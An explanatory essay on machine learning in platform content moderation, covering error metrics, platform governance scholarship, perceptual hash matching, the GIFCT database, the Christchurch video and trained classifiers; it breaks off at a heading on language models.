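# Machine Learning as an Answer to Content Moderation: Platform Governance, Accuracy and Fairness

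## What content moderation is and how its mistakes are counted

Content moderation means deciding which posts and accounts an online platform removes, restricts, labels or leaves up, and enforcing those decisions. Every service that lets strangers publish does some of it, from a hobby forum with a single administrator to Facebook and YouTube. On the largest services, software now makes many of these decisions. In one six-month period of 2026, platforms reported about 3.8 billion moderation decisions to the European Commission, and software made 43% of them with no person involved.

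Companies and lawmakers have long hoped that machine learning, software that learns statistical patterns from examples, would solve the problems of moderating at this scale. Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach note in *Algorithmic content moderation* (2020) that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, referred to AI as the future solution dozens of times when he testified before the US Congress in 2018. Judging whether machine learning can solve these problems requires knowing what moderation involves and what it means to do it badly.

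### A broad definition and a narrow one

In *The Virtues of Moderation*, the legal scholar Grimmelmann (2015) defines moderation broadly as any governance mechanism that serves to "structure participation in a community to facilitate cooperation and prevent abuse". He identifies four techniques: excluding people, putting a price on participation, organising what readers see, and setting norms. By this definition, YouTube's moderators include the users who flag videos, the algorithms that collate those flags and the employees who watch the flagged videos. A reader who types "NO SPOILERS!" under a review is also moderating a little.

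Grimmelmann illustrates what happens without moderation with the "wikitorial", an editorial on the Iraq War that the Los Angeles Times put online in June 2005 for any reader to rewrite. By the second day trolls were posting hardcore pornography, and the paper shut the page in under 48 hours. Wikipedia, the model for the experiment, was just as open to vandals but survived, and Grimmelmann attributes the difference to moderation.

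Gorwa and colleagues use a narrower definition because they study the software that large commercial platforms run. They look at systems that classify what users upload, by matching it to known items or predicting its category, and that lead to a decision such as removing a post, blocking it in one country or closing an account. They call this hard moderation. In soft moderation, the platform leaves the content up but flags it, labels it or shows it to fewer people.

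The line between hard and soft moderation is not entirely clear, even in their article. The text counts recommender systems, social norms and the whole design of a site as soft moderation, while the typology lists only flagging and downranking. The shorter list is more useful, since the longer one makes nearly everything a platform does moderation. It is also closer to the law. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union law that sets duties for online platforms, defines content moderation to include demoting a post or cutting off its advertising income as well as removing it (Council of the EU, 2022). Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, describes its enforcement as "remove, reduce and inform". Removing is hard moderation, and the other two are soft.

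### One post, from rule to appeal

Suppose a woman comments on a friend's Facebook photo and greets her with a slur for the group they both belong to. The two of them understand it as affectionate, but a stranger who sees only the comment can't know that. Meta's *How review teams work* notes that a word historically used as a racial slur can be hate speech from one person and self-empowerment from another.

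Moderation starts before a user types anything, when Meta's policy staff write the Community Standards, the company's public rules. They have to decide how an attack differs from a group's use of a word it has reclaimed.

When she posts, software checks the comment against those standards. For hate speech the usual tool is a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to score how likely a post is to belong to a category. According to *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025), platforms have automatically removed posts with very high scores and sent those with lower scores to a human reviewer. They take no action on posts with still lower scores unless another user reports them. Meta has shifted towards user reports. In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that the company would wait for a report before acting on less severe violations, and that its filters would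 need "much higher confidence before taking down content".

Reporting a post does not guarantee that a person will review it. If Meta's software can analyse the post, it either acts or takes no action, without human review. Otherwise the post joins a queue. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* explains that automation routes it to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge. The order of the queue depends on how much harm a post could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. A comment under a private photo ranks low on potential harm and speed of spread. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) warned that, with more automation, the company's teams would be less likely to review low-severity reports about content few people see. So the woman's comment may wait a long time, or no person may ever read it.

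If a reviewer does get to the comment, they may see a note with it on how people use the word. They can leave the comment up, take it down or pass it to specialists on the policy or operations teams. Meta also uses reviewers' decisions to train its software, so a misreading can affect how the software treats other comments.

If the platform removes the comment and the woman lives in the EU, the DSA entitles her to a statement of reasons. The platform must tell her what it did, which facts and rule it relied on, whether it used automation, and how she can contest the decision. She then has at least six months to complain to the platform for free, and the platform may not use automation alone to decide her complaint. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that about 30% of the 165 million decisions that EU users contested were reversed.

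### The people in the process

Policy staff work for the platform, but many of the people who review queued content work for outside firms. Meta gives an undated count of over 15,000 reviewers working in more than 80 languages, and it has long hired some of them through firms such as Accenture, as Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports. Gorwa and colleagues note that many of the industry's moderators are contractors in the Global South, and that research has documented their taxing working conditions and damage to their mental health.

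Volunteers were the first content moderators, and they still moderate Wikipedia and Reddit. *Reconsidering Community Self-Moderation* (Seering, 2020) opens with a bulletin board that went online in the San Francisco Bay Area in May 1978. Administrators of such boards and forums belonged to the communities they moderated and knew the members and their jokes. Contractors working through a queue of strangers' posts lack this familiarity. A volunteer in a small group might well have known that the two women were friends.

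The contracted part of this workforce is due to shrink. Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would rely less on outside vendors and give more enforcement work to newer AI systems, once they consistently outperform its current methods. These systems use large language models, which are general models trained on very large amounts of text that can follow written instructions. They would take over the reading and deciding that fills a reviewer's day. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, people will still write the rules, test the models, make the most complex decisions and have the final say on appeals against the loss of an account.

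### Counting the mistakes

A moderation system can make two kinds of mistakes. A false positive is an allowed post that the system treats as a violation, such as the affectionate comment if the rules permit it and the platform removes it. A false negative is a post that breaks the rules but stays up.

In the example below, 50 of 1,000 posts break a rule. A classifier gives each post a score between 0 and 1, and the system acts on posts that score above a threshold that the platform sets. The numbers are invented, but their pattern is typical.

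| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking posts acted on | 40 | 20 |
| Allowed posts acted on (false positives) | 40 | 2 |
| Rule-breaking posts left alone (false negatives) | 10 | 30 |
| Allowed posts left alone | 910 | 948 |
| Precision | 40 of 80 = 50% | 20 of 22 = 91% |
| Recall | 40 of 50 = 80% | 20 of 50 = 40% |

Precision is the share of the posts acted on that broke the rule. Recall is the share of the rule-breaking posts that the system acted on. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 prevents 38 wrongful removals but leaves 20 more violations up. No threshold eliminates both errors with a given classifier, so the choice depends on which mistake is worse. That will differ between death threats and rude words, and it can't be determined from the classifier's scores. When Zuckerberg demanded higher confidence, he was asking for a move from the left column towards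 the right one.

Accuracy, the share of all 1,000 decisions that were correct, is the figure to be most careful with. At a threshold of 0.5 it is 95%, but a system that never acted on anything would also score 95%, because 950 of the posts were fine. Kayyali points out that a company that calls a classifier "99% accurate" may mean accuracy, precision or recall. These numbers can differ greatly.

The two thresholds can also work together, as they did when the woman's comment was sent to a reviewer. Software removes the 22 posts that score 0.9 or more. The 58 that score between 0.5 and 0.9 go to reviewers, and 20 of those break the rule. If the reviewers judged every post correctly, the system would catch 40 of the 50 violations and wrongly remove only two posts, for a precision of 95% and a recall of 80%. That is better than either column of the table. But people must read 58 of every 1,000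 posts, or 58 million of every billion, and reviewers also make mistakes. No reviewer sees the ten violations that score below 0.5 unless a user complains.

In practice, platforms have to estimate precision and recall from samples. Precision is easier to estimate. Meta's *Precision* describes taking a sample of the content the company acted on and having people label it again, in some cases with two labellers and a third to break ties. Recall is harder because it requires searching for violations in everything the platform left alone, where they are rare. The error rate also depends on the denominator. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, wrongful removals make up about one in ten of all removals but fewer than one in 1,000 of all posts.

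### Prevalence

Prevalence is the share of content that breaks the rules, and it comes in two versions. In the example above, 5% of posts were violations. Platforms usually prefer to count views, on the reasoning in Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) that content does harm by being seen. The company compares the measure to testing the air for a pollutant. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, who work at the image-sharing platform Pinterest, write it as

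$$\theta = \frac{\sum_j C_j Y_j}{\sum_j C_j}$$

where $C_j$ is the number of views that item $j$ received in a day and $Y_j$ is 1 if the item breaks the rule and 0 if it does not. If the 1,000 posts drew 100,000 views between them and the 50 violations drew 1,000 of those, prevalence by views is 1%. Let one of the 50 go viral and pick up another 25,000 views, and it jumps to about 21%, with not one extra violation on the site.

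User reports give a poor picture of harm, though they would be cheaper to count, because people leave many harms unreported and rarely report forbidden material that they went looking for. Pinterest instead draws a sample every day, favouring items that are widely seen or that its safety models rate as risky. It then corrects for this by giving less weight to items that were more likely to be selected. A large language model labels the sample using the written policy, at less than a tenth of the cost of human labelling. Dobi and colleagues found that its accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers'.

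When violations are rare, small labelling errors can greatly distort measured prevalence. Suppose one view in 1,000 is of a violation, and the labeller catches 90% of violations but also wrongly marks 1% of innocent items. Measured prevalence would be about 1.1%, eleven times the true figure of 0.1%. A standard formula corrects for this if the labeller's error rates are known. Pinterest prefers to keep the headline number simple and monitor those error rates separately.

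Prevalence also counts only violations that people see, whether the platform missed them, misjudged them or acted too late. It excludes wrongful removals, so a company could lower its prevalence by deleting everything doubtful, including the woman's comment.

All of these measures, including those in the table, rest on the assumption that someone knows which posts break the rule. That assumption is mostly harmless for spam. But two careful reviewers may disagree about a slur between friends, and a third vote settles the label without making it correct. Software can clearly detect and sort much of the content, and Meta is betting that it can also make most of the decisions. The question is which parts of this work machine learning can do, and which problems remain even if it does them well.

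## Platform governance as an idea and a field of study

Some of the remaining problems are about authority. In the case of the affectionate comment, Meta's staff wrote the rule on slurs, chose the score at which software acts and decided who would hear a complaint. Even if the classifier never made a mistake, Meta's staff would still make all three choices. Platform governance is the study of who makes such choices and who can force a change in them.

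In *What is Platform Governance?* (2019), the political scientist Robert Gorwa defined the term as the layers of relationships that structure how platform companies, users, advertisers, governments and other political actors deal with one another. "Governance" had mostly meant a government's ability to make and enforce rules and deliver services. In the 1990s, scholars of international relations extended it to private bodies because corporations were making some of the rules that people lived under. Gorwa used the word in this broader sense, in which Facebook's terms of service, its algorithms and the gender options on its sign-up page are all governance.

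Gorwa borrows a rough division of responsibility from Helberger and colleagues, in which companies design the online environment, users decide how to behave in it, and governments set the ground rules. When a hateful post spreads, all three have usually contributed, so it is hard to say who should be held responsible. Besides content moderation, platform governance covers how people earn money on a platform, what its design lets them do, and the laws that bind the company.

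### Governing and being governed

Tarleton Gillespie, a communication scholar at Microsoft Research, distinguishes governance *of* platforms from governance *by* platforms. He made the distinction in an essay that he posted on the blog Culture Digitally as *Governance of and by platforms* and published as *Regulation of and by platforms* (2017). Governance of platforms means the policies that determine a platform's liability for what its users post. Governance by platforms means the company's own curating of content and policing of users. The DSA's requirement that Meta give the woman a statement of reasons is governance of a platform, and Meta's removal of her comment is governance by one.

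The law only partly explains how platforms treat their users. Gillespie writes that platforms also want to keep users whom abuse would drive away, placate advertisers and protect their image, and that they have ethical commitments of their own. Gorwa reminds readers that platforms are companies. Google spent more on lobbying in Washington in 2017 than any other firm, and platforms hire contractors to keep their workforces small and fairly cheap. Replacing reviewers with software is therefore also a business decision, regardless of how well the software works.

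Gorwa distinguishes self-governance, external governance and co-governance. Under self-governance, a company makes its own rules and reports on them as it sees fit. This can be quick, as when Facebook adopted many provisions of the Honest Ads Act, a US bill on political advertising, without waiting for Congress to pass it. Self-governance also keeps governments away from decisions about speech, which matters most where they are keen to censor. But nobody can make the company keep its promises if it changes its mind. For example, Zuckerberg raised the confidence that Meta's filters require without needing anyone else's consent.

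External governance means binding law, such as the DSA, data protection rules or competition law. Co-governance gives outsiders a share in decisions, perhaps through a body modelled on the press councils that set standards for newspapers. Facebook once let users vote on policy changes but soon dropped the experiment.

### The governance triangle

*The platform governance triangle* (Gorwa, 2019) shows who controls a governance arrangement by adapting a diagram that the political scientists Abbott and Snidal drew for industries such as forestry and mining. States, firms and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) each have a corner, and the NGO corner includes academics and individual activists. An arrangement sits closer to whichever party has more influence over it.

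Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017, known as NetzDG, is an example of platform governance by the state. It required large social networks to remove "evidently unlawful" material within 24 hours of a complaint or face fines.

Facebook's oversight body, which became the Oversight Board, belongs in the firm corner. Zuckerberg promised in 2018 that users would be able to appeal to an independent body, and some legal scholars thought the company was developing a judicial branch. Gorwa was less impressed and compared the plan with the advisory and certification bodies that mining and manufacturing firms had long set up for themselves.

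The Global Network Initiative brings together firms and NGOs. Yahoo, Google and Microsoft launched it in 2008 with groups such as Human Rights Watch, to agree on how to handle government demands for takedowns and user data. The members deliberately excluded governments. Google began publishing figures on takedown requests in 2010, and Facebook did the same in 2013 after joining the initiative.

Gorwa treats these positions, which date from 2019, as approximate. The triangle is most useful for showing what each party lacks. NGOs can be independent and represent the public, but they cannot run a moderation system. Firms can run one, but they have profits to protect. States can impose penalties, but they depend on a firm's managers to carry out their orders. The firm therefore usually applies the rules, whoever writes them, and on a large platform software does much of the moderation.

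This gives governments a way to spread automation without legislating for it. The EU's code of conduct on hate speech was negotiated between states and firms, largely without civil society groups, and companies signed it voluntarily but under the threat of legislation. Without a parliamentary vote, the code encouraged companies to pool their records of terrorist material through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body that has focused on improving automated removal. NetzDG did go through a parliament, but its text did not need to mention machine learning because, as Gorwa and colleagues point out, its short deadlines effectively force large platforms to automate.

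### How the field formed

*Platform Governance as Reflexive Coordination*, a 2017 conference paper from the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, found that scholars were turning to the subject but had little theory and few studies that followed platforms over time. Several of the field's best-known works appeared over the next two years.

Klonick (2018) opens *The New Governors* with a Facebook Live stream from the summer of 2016 that showed the aftermath of the police shooting of Philando Castile. The stream disappeared while people were watching and returned a few hours later with a warning label. Facebook blamed a "technical glitch" and gave no details. To learn what rules and procedures lay behind decisions like this one, Klonick interviewed current and former employees of large platforms and studied internal documents from Facebook, Twitter and YouTube.

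Klonick asked why platforms moderated so elaborately when US law barely required it. Before 1996, court rulings had suggested that a service might be liable for its users' posts if it edited them, but not if it left them alone. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act removed that risk by giving platforms broad immunity. Klonick found that they moderated out of a sense of corporate responsibility and because users would leave a site that did not meet their expectations. American ideas of free speech shaped how far their moderation went.

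The systems they built looked much like law. They had detailed rules and people trained to apply them, and the platforms revised the rules under pressure from governments, journalists and outside groups. Zuckerberg had called Facebook "more like a government than a traditional company". Klonick calls the platforms "new governors", placing them between the state and the people who speak. Her main worry is that users lose a fair chance to take part and have no direct way to hold the company to account. She wants platforms to reform their own procedures first, with regulation only if that fails.

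Gillespie (2018), in *Custodians of the Internet*, puts more weight on the commercial motive. The open web already let anyone publish, so a platform has to offer something better ordered, and moderation is a large part of what it sells. If he is right, a company cannot automate moderation the way it might automate payroll, because changing how it moderates changes the product.

Sarah T. Roberts, of the University of California, Los Angeles, studied the people who do this work and named it commercial content moderation. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) summarises her findings. A typical moderator at a contracted firm reviews hundreds of items a day, spending seconds on each, under complex rules that often change. Automation does not entirely remove this hidden labour, because classifiers learn from examples that other low-profile workers have labelled.

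In *Lawless* (2019), the legal scholar Nicolas Suzor looks to the rule of law for ways to make such private power legitimate. He argues that a platform should publish clear rules, apply them consistently, give reasons for its decisions and let people appeal. Existing law requires little of this, he notes, and leaves companies with almost absolute power over how their platforms run. Suzor's standards apply to software as much as to people. A classifier can be more consistent than a tired reviewer, but a score of 0.93 doesn't explain to a user why a post was removed.

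Standards of this kind are harder to apply beyond the biggest companies. Robyn Caplan's 2018 report *Content or Context Moderation?* describes three types of moderation. In artisanal moderation, a small in-house team discusses cases one at a time, as at the video site Vimeo. Community-reliant platforms such as Reddit and Wikipedia set general policies and leave most decisions to volunteers. Industrial platforms such as Facebook and YouTube separate the people who write the rules from the thousands who apply them, and favour consistency over context. Caplan's *Networked Platform Governance* (2023) examines how platforms pass responsibility for content policy to outside partners.

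Caplan's types matter for any fair comparison between human and automated moderation. Industrial moderation had already lost some of the context that critics fear losing to automation, even before classifiers were involved.

### Single posts or whole systems

In *Governing Online Speech* (2021), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues against viewing content moderation as a kind of court, as much public argument does. In that view, a moderator applies a rule to each post, and justice requires a chance to appeal.

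On 6 March 2020 Facebook banned advertisements for medical face masks to stop people from profiting from the pandemic. A month later the New York Times reported that Facebook's automated systems were blocking volunteers who sewed masks for medical workers. BuzzFeed News found that scammers were still running mask advertisements. Facebook relaxed the ban in June, after health authorities changed their advice.

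Douek says that at this scale any version of the ban would have produced both kinds of mistake. The useful questions are therefore how many errors to accept and which kind to prefer, rather than how to correct each wrong decision. She calls this approach probability and pairs it with proportionality, which means weighing speech against other interests and demanding a stronger justification for a greater restriction. Early in the pandemic, platforms knowingly accepted more errors than usual because they judged it worse to leave false health claims alone. Douek thinks platforms constantly make such trade-offs and should be far more open about their reasoning and their error rates.

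Setting a classifier's threshold is this kind of choice. Even with better software, someone would still have had to decide how many volunteers it was acceptable to block in order to stop a scam.

Douek (2022) argues in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* that correcting individual errors after the fact cannot make platforms accountable, because the important decisions come earlier, in the design of the system. Lawmakers who keep adding appeal rights risk producing what she calls "accountability theater". According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, the alternative is for regulators to learn more from administrative law, which deals with how agencies run large programmes, and less from the courtroom.

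Klonick (2023), in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, replies that scholars never held the view Douek attacks. She rereads the eight works Douek cites as evidence of that view, including her own *The New Governors*. Douek quotes an article by Kyle Langvardt as an example of faith in individual hearings, but in the same passage Langvardt writes that individual challenges will not "translate to anything systemic". Klonick is hardly a neutral judge here, but she supports her case well with quotations and has the stronger argument about the history of the field.

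Klonick also objects to what Douek proposes. She argues that a theory of the whole system cannot discard individual decisions, because they are part of the system. She adds that setting systemic reform against individual rights could deprive users of protections that advocates spent years winning, and she is wary of Douek's proposal to have a government agency supervise platforms.

The earlier figures support both of them. In the worked example, appeals could undo some of the false positives if the users affected complained, but Douek seems right that they would not change the threshold. Yet complaints by EU users have led to about 50 million reversals, each correcting a decision about someone's post or account. Better average results for everyone else would not have corrected those decisions. Reversals also show where a system goes wrong, so anyone supervising the whole system would want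 appeals to continue.

Keller (2022), in *The DSA's Industrial Model for Content Moderation*, also questions the whole enterprise. She suspects that lawmakers hope to make governing messy human behaviour calculable by piling up rules and procedures, and compares the result to the map in a Borges story that is as large as the country it depicts. Her concern applies equally to supervisors' error targets and users' appeal forms.

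### Beyond Facebook

By 2020, some of the field's leading scholars thought it was studying too few places. In *Expanding the debate about content moderation*, Gillespie, Aufderheide and colleagues (2020) complained that scandals and the largest American platforms set the agenda for both researchers and lawmakers. A law written with Facebook in mind will probably bind other platforms too, and the biggest companies can best afford to comply.

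Ysabel Gerrard's contribution uses the example of Fling, an app for sending pictures to strangers, to show how hard it is to regulate start-ups. Fling became popular immediately and soon filled up with sexual images that men used to harass women. Apple removed it from the App Store even though a full-time team was working on the problem. Strict duties might put such a company out of business early, while loose ones leave its users unprotected. Gerrard doesn't claim to have a formula for setting these duties, but she suggests that policymakers help start-ups that grow faster than their moderation teams.

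Apple's part in that story fits a wider pattern that Gillespie describes, in which companies that host websites, process payments or run app stores also decide who may speak, usually with less procedure than Facebook follows. In 2017 the head of Cloudflare, which provides services to websites, cut off the neo-Nazi site Daily Stormer but said he should not have the power to do so. Losing one payment service does not silence anyone, but it begins to look like censorship when every service cuts someone off at once.

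Ariadna Matamoros-Fernández examines how WhatsApp moderates even though encryption hides messages from the company. WhatsApp uses machine learning to spot abusive accounts by their behaviour and disables more than two million a month. It also scans profile pictures, which it does not encrypt, and has limited how many times people can forward a message.

Sarah Myers West asked people what it was like to have an account suspended, and the effects that stood out had little to do with speech. Some had lost touch with distant relatives. Artists had lost the followers they sold their work to, and disabled users worried that nobody would notice if their health got worse. The usual error counts leave out these harms because they weigh every false positive equally.

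Aram Sinnreich makes the boldest claim in the collection, that democracy cannot survive algorithmic moderation. One of his reasons is that a platform makes the rules, judges the cases and hands out the penalties, powers that democracies keep apart. But he grants that this is true however a platform moderates, even if it relies on human reviewers. Software may still make such power harder to see or question.

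Recent work has followed parts of this agenda. For *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) collected 2,518 web pages from 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025 to find rules on text, images and video made with AI. Just over two-thirds of the platforms had explicit rules. Most commonly, platforms extended their existing rules to AI-generated posts or asked for them to be labelled. Some restricted particular uses of AI or limited what people could earn from AI-generated content. Others put safeguards on their own AI tools or helped users control how much AI-generated content they saw.

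Many platforms now both police this content and offer tools for making it, so the old division between a company that hosts and users who create no longer fits very well. The study covers platforms' written rules in mid-2025, not how they enforce them.

Blackwell held design workshops with 33 professionals from technology companies and civil society, including people who enforce platform rules and some who study or criticise that enforcement. They largely agreed on what good moderation requires, including consistency, attention to context and openness, and they thought companies were failing to provide it. They blamed too little investment in safety, poor treatment of workers and the pressure to apply one set of rules to the whole world. Thirty-three people cannot represent a profession that its own association puts at more than 100,000, but they know things about these systems that outsiders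 have mostly had to guess. Blackwell also describes the field in terms of businesses, states, the public and the working class, which gives moderators a place they lack in Gorwa's triangle.

### What researchers cannot see

Workshops like Blackwell's are rare partly because companies bind their staff with non-disclosure agreements, and repeated layoffs make people even more careful. Researchers across the field struggle to get information from companies. When Gorwa and colleagues surveyed automated moderation in 2020, they had to rely on press releases, company papers and journalism, and they warned that they had almost certainly missed some systems. Klonick's account took three years of interviews. Gao and colleagues could study 40 platforms because they used only public pages.

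Organizations meant to hold companies accountable can be just as closed. Members of the Global Network Initiative sign agreements not to discuss confidential matters from board meetings, and the public sees only the most general results of its audits. Gorwa found that the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism published very little about its operations.

As a result, outsiders often have to take a company's word for whether a measure worked. WhatsApp reported that its limits and labels had cut forwarding by 25% worldwide, but Matamoros-Fernández notes that nobody outside the company could check the figure because only WhatsApp has the data.

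## How software moderates: matching, classifying and applying written rules

Companies keep the details of their moderation systems private, but the methods they use come from published computer science. Software can match an upload against a list of known items, or classify a post using patterns learned from earlier decisions. Since about 2023, it has also been able to apply rules written in ordinary language. People make the important judgments at a different point in each method, so the methods tend to fail in different ways.

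### Matching copies

Matching starts with a hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. Comparing two hashes takes far less computing than comparing two videos bit by bit, so a platform can check every upload against a long list of hashes of banned files. Companies can also share these hashes without sharing the banned material itself.

A cryptographic hash, such as SHA-256, identifies exact copies. Software publishers use these hashes to let customers check that nobody has tampered with an installation file, which works because any change to the file produces a completely different hash. The same property makes them a poor defence against people who repost banned pictures. Gorwa and colleagues point out that changing the colour of a single pixel, or adding a border or watermark, produces a new hash.

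Platforms therefore mostly use perceptual hashes. These record features that a person would notice, such as the shapes in an image or the frequencies in a recording, so a small change to the file makes only a small change to the hash. A very simple version would shrink a photo to a four-by-four grid of grey squares, then write 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each of the others, producing a 16-bit hash. To compare two hashes, the software counts the positions where they differ, a number known as the Hamming distance.

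| Picture | Fingerprint | Bits that differ from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Banned photo | 1101 0011 1010 0110 | 0 |
| Same photo with a watermark in one corner | 1101 0011 1010 0101 | 2 |
| Unrelated photo | 0110 1001 1100 0011 | 9 |

If the platform treats a distance of three or less as a match, it catches the watermarked copy and ignores the unrelated photo. A higher threshold would catch copies with heavier edits but would also match more unrelated photos.

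Sixteen bits would be far too few in practice. If the bits of unrelated pictures behaved like coin tosses, about one picture in 94 would fall within three bits of any given fingerprint. With 64 bits and the same proportion of permitted differences (12 bits), the figure drops to about one in 4.4 million. But the software compares each upload with the whole list, so an innocent picture would still have roughly a 9% chance of matching at least one of 400,000 entries. A long list therefore needs longer fingerprints or a stricter threshold. Real pictures are also less random than coin tosses, because many pictures of the same kind of scene, such as a sunset, look alike, so engineers have to test their thresholds on real uploads.

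PhotoDNA is the best-known perceptual hash. Microsoft developed it with the computer scientist Hany Farid in 2009 to find known images of child sexual abuse. Facebook later published PDQ, a similar hash for images in general, and a companion for video.

### Who adds to the list

A match shows only that two files look alike, not that the original belonged on the list. Someone decided earlier to list the original, and the people who make that decision differ greatly from list to list.

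Specialist non-profits keep the hash lists for child abuse images. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation assess each image or video as criminal before they add its hash. They added 317,101 hashes in 2025, according to the *Internet Watch Foundation Annual Report 2025*. Many platforms use PhotoDNA to check uploads against a similar database at the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States.

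On YouTube, copyright holders supply the entries for Content ID, a system the company announced in 2007, the year the media group Viacom sued it over pirated clips. A copyright holder uploads a song or film, and YouTube searches for it in existing videos and every new upload. The fingerprint of a song can record which frequencies are present and how loud they are, so Content ID can recognise a live performance as well as a copy of the record. The copyright holder chooses whether YouTube should take a matching video down or hand over a share of the video's advertising revenue. Content ID can't determine whether copyright law permits a particular use, and the copyright holders who supply the entries also benefit from the matches.

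For terrorist material, the platforms themselves fill a shared database run by the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body that Facebook, Google, Twitter and Microsoft founded. According to GIFCT's page on the database, member companies add hashes with labels that describe the content and the group behind it. Other members can record whether they agree with a label. Each company decides what to do with a match.

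The database held 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts in 2024 (GIFCT, 2025). Gorwa and colleagues counted 13 companies using it when they wrote, and GIFCT had 44 members in November 2026 (GIFCT, 2026). Seven members joined in 2025, including TikTok, Roblox and the AI company Anthropic (GIFCT, *Our Impact in 2025*, 2026).

GIFCT limits what members may add to its database, which at first covered only images and videos from groups on the United Nations Security Council's sanctions list. Using the list gave companies an outside authority to point to, but the database also reflected the Security Council's priorities. GIFCT has since extended it to footage that attackers make of their own violence, attackers' manifestos and links to listed material. GIFCT says it did this partly to address a bias towards Islamist extremism in the counterterrorism field. Governments cannot use the database,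 according to GIFCT's *FAQs*, although their representatives hold rotating seats on GIFCT's advisory committee.

### The Christchurch video

Matching was put to a hard public test on 15 March 2019, when a gunman murdered more than 50 people in an attack on worshippers in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed it live on Facebook. Only a few hundred users saw the stream before Facebook took it down, but some of them had copied it. Within hours people were uploading copies to Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, sometimes with watermarks or other edits.

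Facebook said that users tried to upload the video at least 1.5 million times in the first 24 hours, and that its software blocked about 1.2 million of those attempts before anyone could see them. No team of reviewers could have done that. But the remaining 300,000 copies got onto the site, and the total includes only copies that Facebook eventually found.

Within hours of the attack, Facebook had added hashes of about 800 versions of the video to the shared database. Perceptual hashing tolerates small changes, but this one recording needed hundreds of entries because people kept altering it by more than the threshold allowed. A person or another program had to find each new version before matching could stop it.

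When Facebook announced the database in 2016, it said it would not remove matching content automatically. That safeguard had lapsed by 2019, when Facebook blocked hundreds of thousands of uploads of the Christchurch video with no human review. Few people would object to this, since almost nobody had a good reason to post the full video. Still, Gorwa and colleagues could not establish whether staff at each company had checked the 800 hashes before using them, or which other entries led to automatic blocking.

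GIFCT has since built a standing procedure for such attacks. It used the procedure seven times in 2024 and, according to its *Incident Response* (2026), again in October 2026 after an attack in Kuching, Malaysia.

### Learning from labelled examples

A list of known material could not have stopped the original Christchurch stream, because nobody had seen it before. Software has to generalise from earlier examples to find new material.

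Early filters used lists of forbidden words. They caught innocent words that contained rude ones and missed insults that used no listed word. Programmers then added rules for phrases such as "get lost!" or "you jerk". A classifier replaces these handmade rules with patterns it extracts from examples.

Suppose a forum bans personal attacks. Its staff write a guideline, collect a few thousand comments and pay people to label each one 1 for an attack or 0 for anything else. A simple classifier gives every word a weight. To score a comment, it adds the weights of the words to a fixed starting value and converts the total, $z$, into a number between 0 and 1:

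$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Before training, the starting value and all the weights are zero, so every comment scores 0.5. The program then works through the labelled comments. After each one it changes the starting value, and the weight of every word in the comment, by

$$\Delta w = \eta\,(y - p)$$

where $y$ is the human label, $p$ is the current score and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Take "You idiot", which the labellers marked 1. With $\eta$ at 0.2, the weights of "you" and "idiot" and the starting value each rise by 0.1, and the comment's score goes from 0.50 to 0.57. A friendly comment that contains "you" pushes the weight of that word back down. After many rounds the numbers settle. Say the starting value ends at −2, "idiot" at +2.5, "you" at +1 and "thanks" at −2, with every other word at zero. The forum removes comments that score 0.8 or more and sends those between 0.5 and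 0.8 to a reviewer.

| Comment | Total | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| You idiot | 1.5 | 0.82 | Removal |
| You said I was an idiot | 1.5 | 0.82 | Removal |
| I was an idiot yesterday | 0.5 | 0.62 | Review queue |
| Thanks for nothing, you idiot | −0.5 | 0.38 | No action |

The classifier gets two of these comments wrong. The second complains about an insult but contains the same weighted words as the insult. The last is an attack that the classifier misses because it is sarcastic. This classifier ignores word order. Modern ones process each word together with the words around it and would probably tell these cases apart. Developers still train them in much the same way, by adjusting weights until the scores agree with the labels.

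People shape the result at almost every step. The forum's staff decide which comments to collect and whether quoting an insult counts as an attack. If the labellers treat self-directed insults as attacks, the weight of "idiot" goes up. People also settle the labellers' disagreements and choose the figure of 0.8.

Labels are the weakest of these foundations, according to Dave Willner, who helped write Facebook's first content policies and later led trust and safety at OpenAI. In Iyer's *Transcript* (2024) of a talk at Harvard, Willner recalls asking 12 experienced Facebook employees to decide, without conferring, which images they would report as child sexual abuse. They agreed only about 40% of the time. A classifier trained on such decisions reproduces their inconsistency. Its score of 0.95 means only that a post resembles others that people marked as violations. The written rule is not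 part of the calculation, so a traditional classifier has to infer the policy from the examples, as OpenAI notes in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025).

In 2018 Facebook said that it removed suspected terrorist posts automatically only when its classifier's confidence was high enough to suggest that it would be more accurate than human reviewers. Gorwa and colleagues found this claim strange, because one would expect reviewers to supply the correct answers in the first place. A model trained on thousands of decisions may still beat a single reviewer when a panel marks them both, because it can average out a tired individual's mistakes, but that result cannot show that the panel was right.

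Platforms can use a classifier's score without removing content. Twitter's Quality Filter used predictions to make posts less visible, and YouTube has used classifiers to stop advertising on videos with hateful or vulgar language. Websites that use Google's Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity, decide for themselves what to do with the score.

### Giving the rules to a language model

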